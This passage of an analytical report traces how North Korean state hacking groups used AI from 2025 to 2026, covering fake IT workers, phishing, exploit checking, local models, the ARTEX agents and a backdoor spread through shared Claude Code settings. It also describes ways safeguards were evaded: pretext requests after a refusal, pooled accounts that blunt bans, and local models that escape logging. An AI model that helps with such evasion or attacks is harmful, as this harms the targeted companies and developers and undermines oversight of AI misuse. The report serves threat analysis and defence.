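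Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in its August 2025 threat intelligence report that North Korean workers had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and interviews, and then do their jobs at large US technology companies. Anthropic wrote that North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could place. Some of the workers Anthropic observed seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. Anthropic banned their accounts.

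If Anthropic was right, these workers gained a great deal from AI. Google's January conclusion still holds in its narrow sense, because doing a programmer's job is not a new attack technique. But "productivity gains" poorly describes the benefit to someone who could not otherwise do the job. Anthropic's evidence is weaker than its claim, though, because the company could see what the workers asked Claude to do but not what they could have done without it. Someone who requests every line of code may be unable to program, or may be saving time while holding three jobs.

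Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025) also reported that North Korean IT workers had used AI since 2024 to make their operations larger and more sophisticated. Microsoft suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that these workers had created. One worker can run several identities, so the accounts probably belonged to far fewer than 3,000 workers.

In March 2026 Microsoft returned to the subject in *AI as tradecraft* (2026), which used Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet as its main examples. AI helped both groups fabricate identities and misuse their access to employers' systems for long periods at low cost. Microsoft said that greater efficiency leads directly to greater scale in operations meant to earn money, a connection Google had not made in its January 2025 report. Microsoft also found that people still chose the objectives and targets. It had seen hackers experiment with agentic AI, but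 not at scale, and thought that unreliability and operational risk were holding them back.

### Google's updates from November 2025 to May 2026

In November 2025 Google changed its general assessment. It wrote that hackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were deploying new malware that queries a language model while it runs. Google attributed none of its five examples to North Korea, and the only one it tied to a government belonged to Russian hackers. It described two North Korean groups separately and judged them differently.

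UNC1069, which steals cryptocurrency, asked Gemini about cryptocurrency concepts and where wallet applications keep their data. It also had Gemini write lures, including work excuses and requests to reschedule meetings, written in Spanish. Later it tried to get code for stealing cryptocurrency and a fake software-update notice to trick people into giving up their passwords. Google disabled the account and said the activity was similar to what it had found in January.

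The Spanish messages do not fit that comparison perfectly, because an operator who knows no Spanish could not write them without help. Gemini may therefore have supplied a missing skill as well as saving time. Google noted that such help lets hackers reach more targets. But free translation services could already do much of the same work, so the gain over them may have been small.

Google had also seen UNC1069 use fake images and videos of people in the cryptocurrency industry to persuade targets to install malware disguised as video-call software. It did not say which tool had produced the images and videos. In January it had only seen APT43 visit image generators, and had not found any pictures the group had made.

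UNC4899, the other group, had used Gemini to develop code, research exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and improve its tools. Google thought the group was probably preparing to attack web browsers and edge devices, such as the firewalls that connect a company's network to the internet. It put this activity under the heading "Attempting to Develop Novel Capabilities with AI" and did not compare it with January's findings. Google disabled the accounts but did not report that the research had produced a working exploit. UNC4899 was therefore attempting more than the January report had described, but there was no evidence that it had become more capable.

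In February 2026 Google reported that UNC2970, a group that poses as corporate recruiters, had used Gemini to profile valuable targets. The group looked for information on major defence and cybersecurity companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries. The job seekers in the January 2025 report had also asked about salaries, but UNC2970 could use this information to make a fake job offer believable to an engineer already working for a defence company. Google said the group's requests blurred the distinction between professional research and preparation for an attack.

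This was research of the kind Google had described in January. Google disabled the assets involved and said it had not yet seen government hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". That is a much higher bar than January's "novel capabilities", because a group could build something new and useful without altering the threat landscape.

In its May 2026 update, Google made its strongest claim to that point about a North Korean group's use of AI. It had observed APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly catalogued software flaws and check whether demonstration exploits for them worked. Google wrote that this gave the group a larger arsenal, one that would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance".

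In January 2025 Google had said that AI let hackers do familiar work faster. Here it judged that APT45 could not practically have done the work without AI, which is a claim about uplift. Any single check might be routine for a skilled analyst, but the number of checks changes what a group can attempt. Suppose, using invented figures, that one check takes an analyst two hours. Three thousand checks would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, and some of the flaws would no longer be useful by the end. A group that can finish in days has an arsenal of exploits it would otherwise lack, even though they all target known flaws.

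Google did not report how many of the exploits worked or whether APT45 used any of them in an attack. It also did not base its judgement that the work was impractical without AI on a measured comparison. The flaws these exploits targeted were already public. Google separately reported an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit it believed hackers had developed with AI, but it attributed that one to criminals and did not think they had used Gemini.

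In May, Google did not repeat its general statement about breakthroughs. It said only that AI had produced no breakthroughs for influence campaigns, and that hackers had found no breakthrough way to bypass the core security of leading models. The January 2025 verdict no longer described all of Google's evidence on North Korea, though the change in May does not amount to a retraction.

### Kimsuky's local models

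On 10 August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians announced that Kimsuky, the group Mandiant equates with APT43, had set up software for running language models on its own machines. The software included Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, which anyone can install, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026). Kimsuky had combined these programs with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model along with the question. Genians thought the tools could help the group automate attacks, analyse stolen material and write more convincing phishing messages, as AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) also reported.

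Both news reports rely on Genians alone. The finding is plausible, since an espionage group that steals large numbers of documents could use a program to search and summarise them, and has a reason not to upload them to an American company. But Genians described what the tools could do and did not show that Kimsuky had used them successfully. Models small enough to run on an ordinary computer are also usually weaker than the largest commercial ones.

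If Genians is right, at least one North Korean group was able to keep its most sensitive prompts out of company logs. Google had suggested in January 2025 that Russian hackers might be doing this. When hackers run a model locally, there is also no company that can refuse their requests or close their accounts. A fall in Kimsuky's use of Gemini could mean that the group had lost interest in AI, or that it had found a more private way to use it.

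### Microsoft's scale of AI adoption

In autumn 2026 attention shifted from chatbots to agents. The main case in Google's *From Prompting to Autonomy*, published on 8 September, was an attacker who used several AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. CyberInsider described the attacker as financially motivated, which does not establish nationality, so the case is not evidence about North Korea. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at GTIG, thought it safe to assume that every hacking group now used AI and had benefited. That claim would include North Korean groups and goes well beyond the tone of January 2025, but it is an assumption and does not measure any group's use of AI.

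Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published on 29 October, found that North Korean hackers were expanding their use of AI, to varying degrees. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) describes how Microsoft ranked the most active groups on a four-stage scale. The table adds the nearest Google name for each group.

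| Stage | Groups | Nearest Google name |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalized (AI throughout the group's work) | Jade Sleet | UNC4899 |
| | Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet | None listed |
| Accelerating | Onyx Sleet | APT45 |
| | Sapphire Sleet | UNC1069 |
| | Diamond Sleet | UNC2970 (unconfirmed) |
| | Pearl Sleet | None listed |
| Expanding | Emerald Sleet | APT43 (partial match) |
| Emerging (still experimenting) | None | None |

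SentinelOne's *Don't Call Us, We'll Call Your APIs* (2026) also matches Jade Sleet with UNC4899, listing both as names for TraderTraitor. The three groups at the top all benefit greatly from working at high volume. Jasper Sleet, the IT worker operation, uses AI to write CVs and interview answers and to keep the stories of its many invented employees consistent. In one week in June 2026, Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for three fake companies, each with its own websites, social media profiles and knowledge of its industry. Microsoft inferred from the speed and range of this work that the group was using generative AI.

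The evidence for Onyx Sleet is more concrete. Microsoft found more than 100 phishing documents from August and September 2026 that contained details specific to their targets. The files' creation times showed that the group had produced dozens of them within minutes. Microsoft considered it highly likely that the group had used AI. A simple template can also generate many documents quickly, but the tailored details make AI a more likely explanation. Microsoft also thought that AI had probably helped Sapphire Sleet produce malware markedly better than its earlier tools. That would be an improvement in quality, whereas the January 2025 report emphasized speed and volume.

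Microsoft's scale measures how widely a group uses AI, not how much it gains, so a group that used AI once to solve its hardest problem could rank below one that used it for everything and gained little. The ranking also depends on what Microsoft can see. Emerald Sleet, which Microsoft and OpenAI had caught using language models by early 2024, ranked lowest of the eight, with only possible signs of AI-generated voice and video. It largely overlaps with Kimsuky, so if Genians is right about the local models, Microsoft may have missed some of the group's use of AI.

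Microsoft concluded that people still directed the operations and that none had become fully autonomous, which resembles what Google reported in January 2025. IntelFusions described North Korea's goals as unchanged but their execution as far faster.

### Agents and coding assistants in November 2026

On 16 November Google published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Its North Korean case was about MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, previously called UNC1069, a group that had broken into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The group used fake recruiter profiles to invite targets to imitation video-call sites, where the targets ran a supposed fix for a technical problem. The profile pictures carried SynthID, a hidden watermark for AI-generated images, according to CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026). EconoTimes' *Suspected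 North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) reported that Google also thought language models had probably written some of the scripts.

Up to this point the group had followed its familiar method, with AI doing some of the preparation. More unusually, once inside, it altered shared settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, in the victims' software projects. When a developer started the assistant, it downloaded a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker hidden access. Cornelißen (2026), in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration*, explained that this required no flaw in Claude Code. The product lets a team share settings that run commands automatically, so anyone who can change the settings can affect every colleague who uses them. The hackers also named their access credentials after Microsoft's Copilot assistant to make them look routine.

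Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, called this an evolution in North Korea's use of generative AI as a weapon. The route is new for North Korean malware, but the attack did not necessarily depend on help from a model. The group exploited developers' trust in their tools, much as earlier hackers had done by tampering with software updates. The January 2025 verdict concerned what hackers could learn or produce with a chatbot, so it largely does not cover this attack. The attribution also remains tentative, since Google referred to a "suspected" cluster. CoinLab noted that the public account did not name the victims or establish any losses.

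The "threshold" in Google's title referred to a system, found on an exposed server, for finding and exploiting software flaws without human direction. Press accounts disagree about what Google established. Cornelißen described it as the first observed case of attackers finding and exploiting flaws with no person involved. According to EconoTimes, Google had verified only that someone had configured the system to do this, not that it had done so. Google did not attribute the system to any group, and comments in Russian make a North Korean origin less likely.

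North Korean groups had nonetheless begun to use AI agents. Since late October, Microsoft had seen Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet using ARTEX, an open-source tool that automates several stages of an intrusion. *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026), which covered Microsoft's follow-up of 25 November, reported that Chinese state hackers had adopted it too. According to *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026), one set of ARTEX's agents plans the attack and another carries out the steps, choosing tools and reporting to a human operator. In some cases attackers gained privileged access within minutes.

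Microsoft stressed that ARTEX introduced no new attack techniques, and Google had said something similar about Gemini 22 months earlier. But the AI's role had changed greatly. In January 2025, a North Korean hacker who asked Gemini for code then had to test, correct and use it. With ARTEX, agents can do much of that work themselves. Microsoft had called agentic AI experimental in March 2026, and by November it reported that two of North Korea's state groups had used an agentic tool.

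### Account closures and other countermeasures

AI companies have responded to most of these findings by closing accounts. Google also passed what it learned to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, which used the information to train Gemini and its filters to refuse similar requests. After the September report, SecurityBrief wrote that Google had again disrupted several campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets.

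Account bans can have a limited effect. Google had disabled UNC1069's Gemini account by November 2025, but a year later the group was using AI-generated portraits and probably AI-written scripts against the same industry. The ban may have slowed the group, but it did not end its access to AI. In May 2026 Google described services that register accounts automatically or pool many of them, which makes banning any single account less important. The hackers it named as users of these services were Chinese, but North Korean groups could use them too. Open-source tools and local models also make bans less effective.

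Refusals have also proved less dependable than they appeared in January 2025, when Google reported that every attempt to get around Gemini's safeguards had failed. By that November, Google had seen a Chinese group get useful answers after a refusal by giving an innocent-sounding reason for the request. Google strengthened the model in response.

Other defences do not require an AI company to identify the user. Cornelißen advised software teams to review changes to a coding assistant's settings as carefully as changes to code. According to IntelFusions, Microsoft recommended that employers catch fake employees by contacting references by phone or video and checking whether a candidate shares a phone number or social media profile with other accounts. It also told them to be suspicious of anyone who cannot appear on camera across several interviews. The camera check works well against workers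 who rely on text chat, but less well against those who can produce a convincing synthetic face. UNC1069 was already using fake video in 2025.
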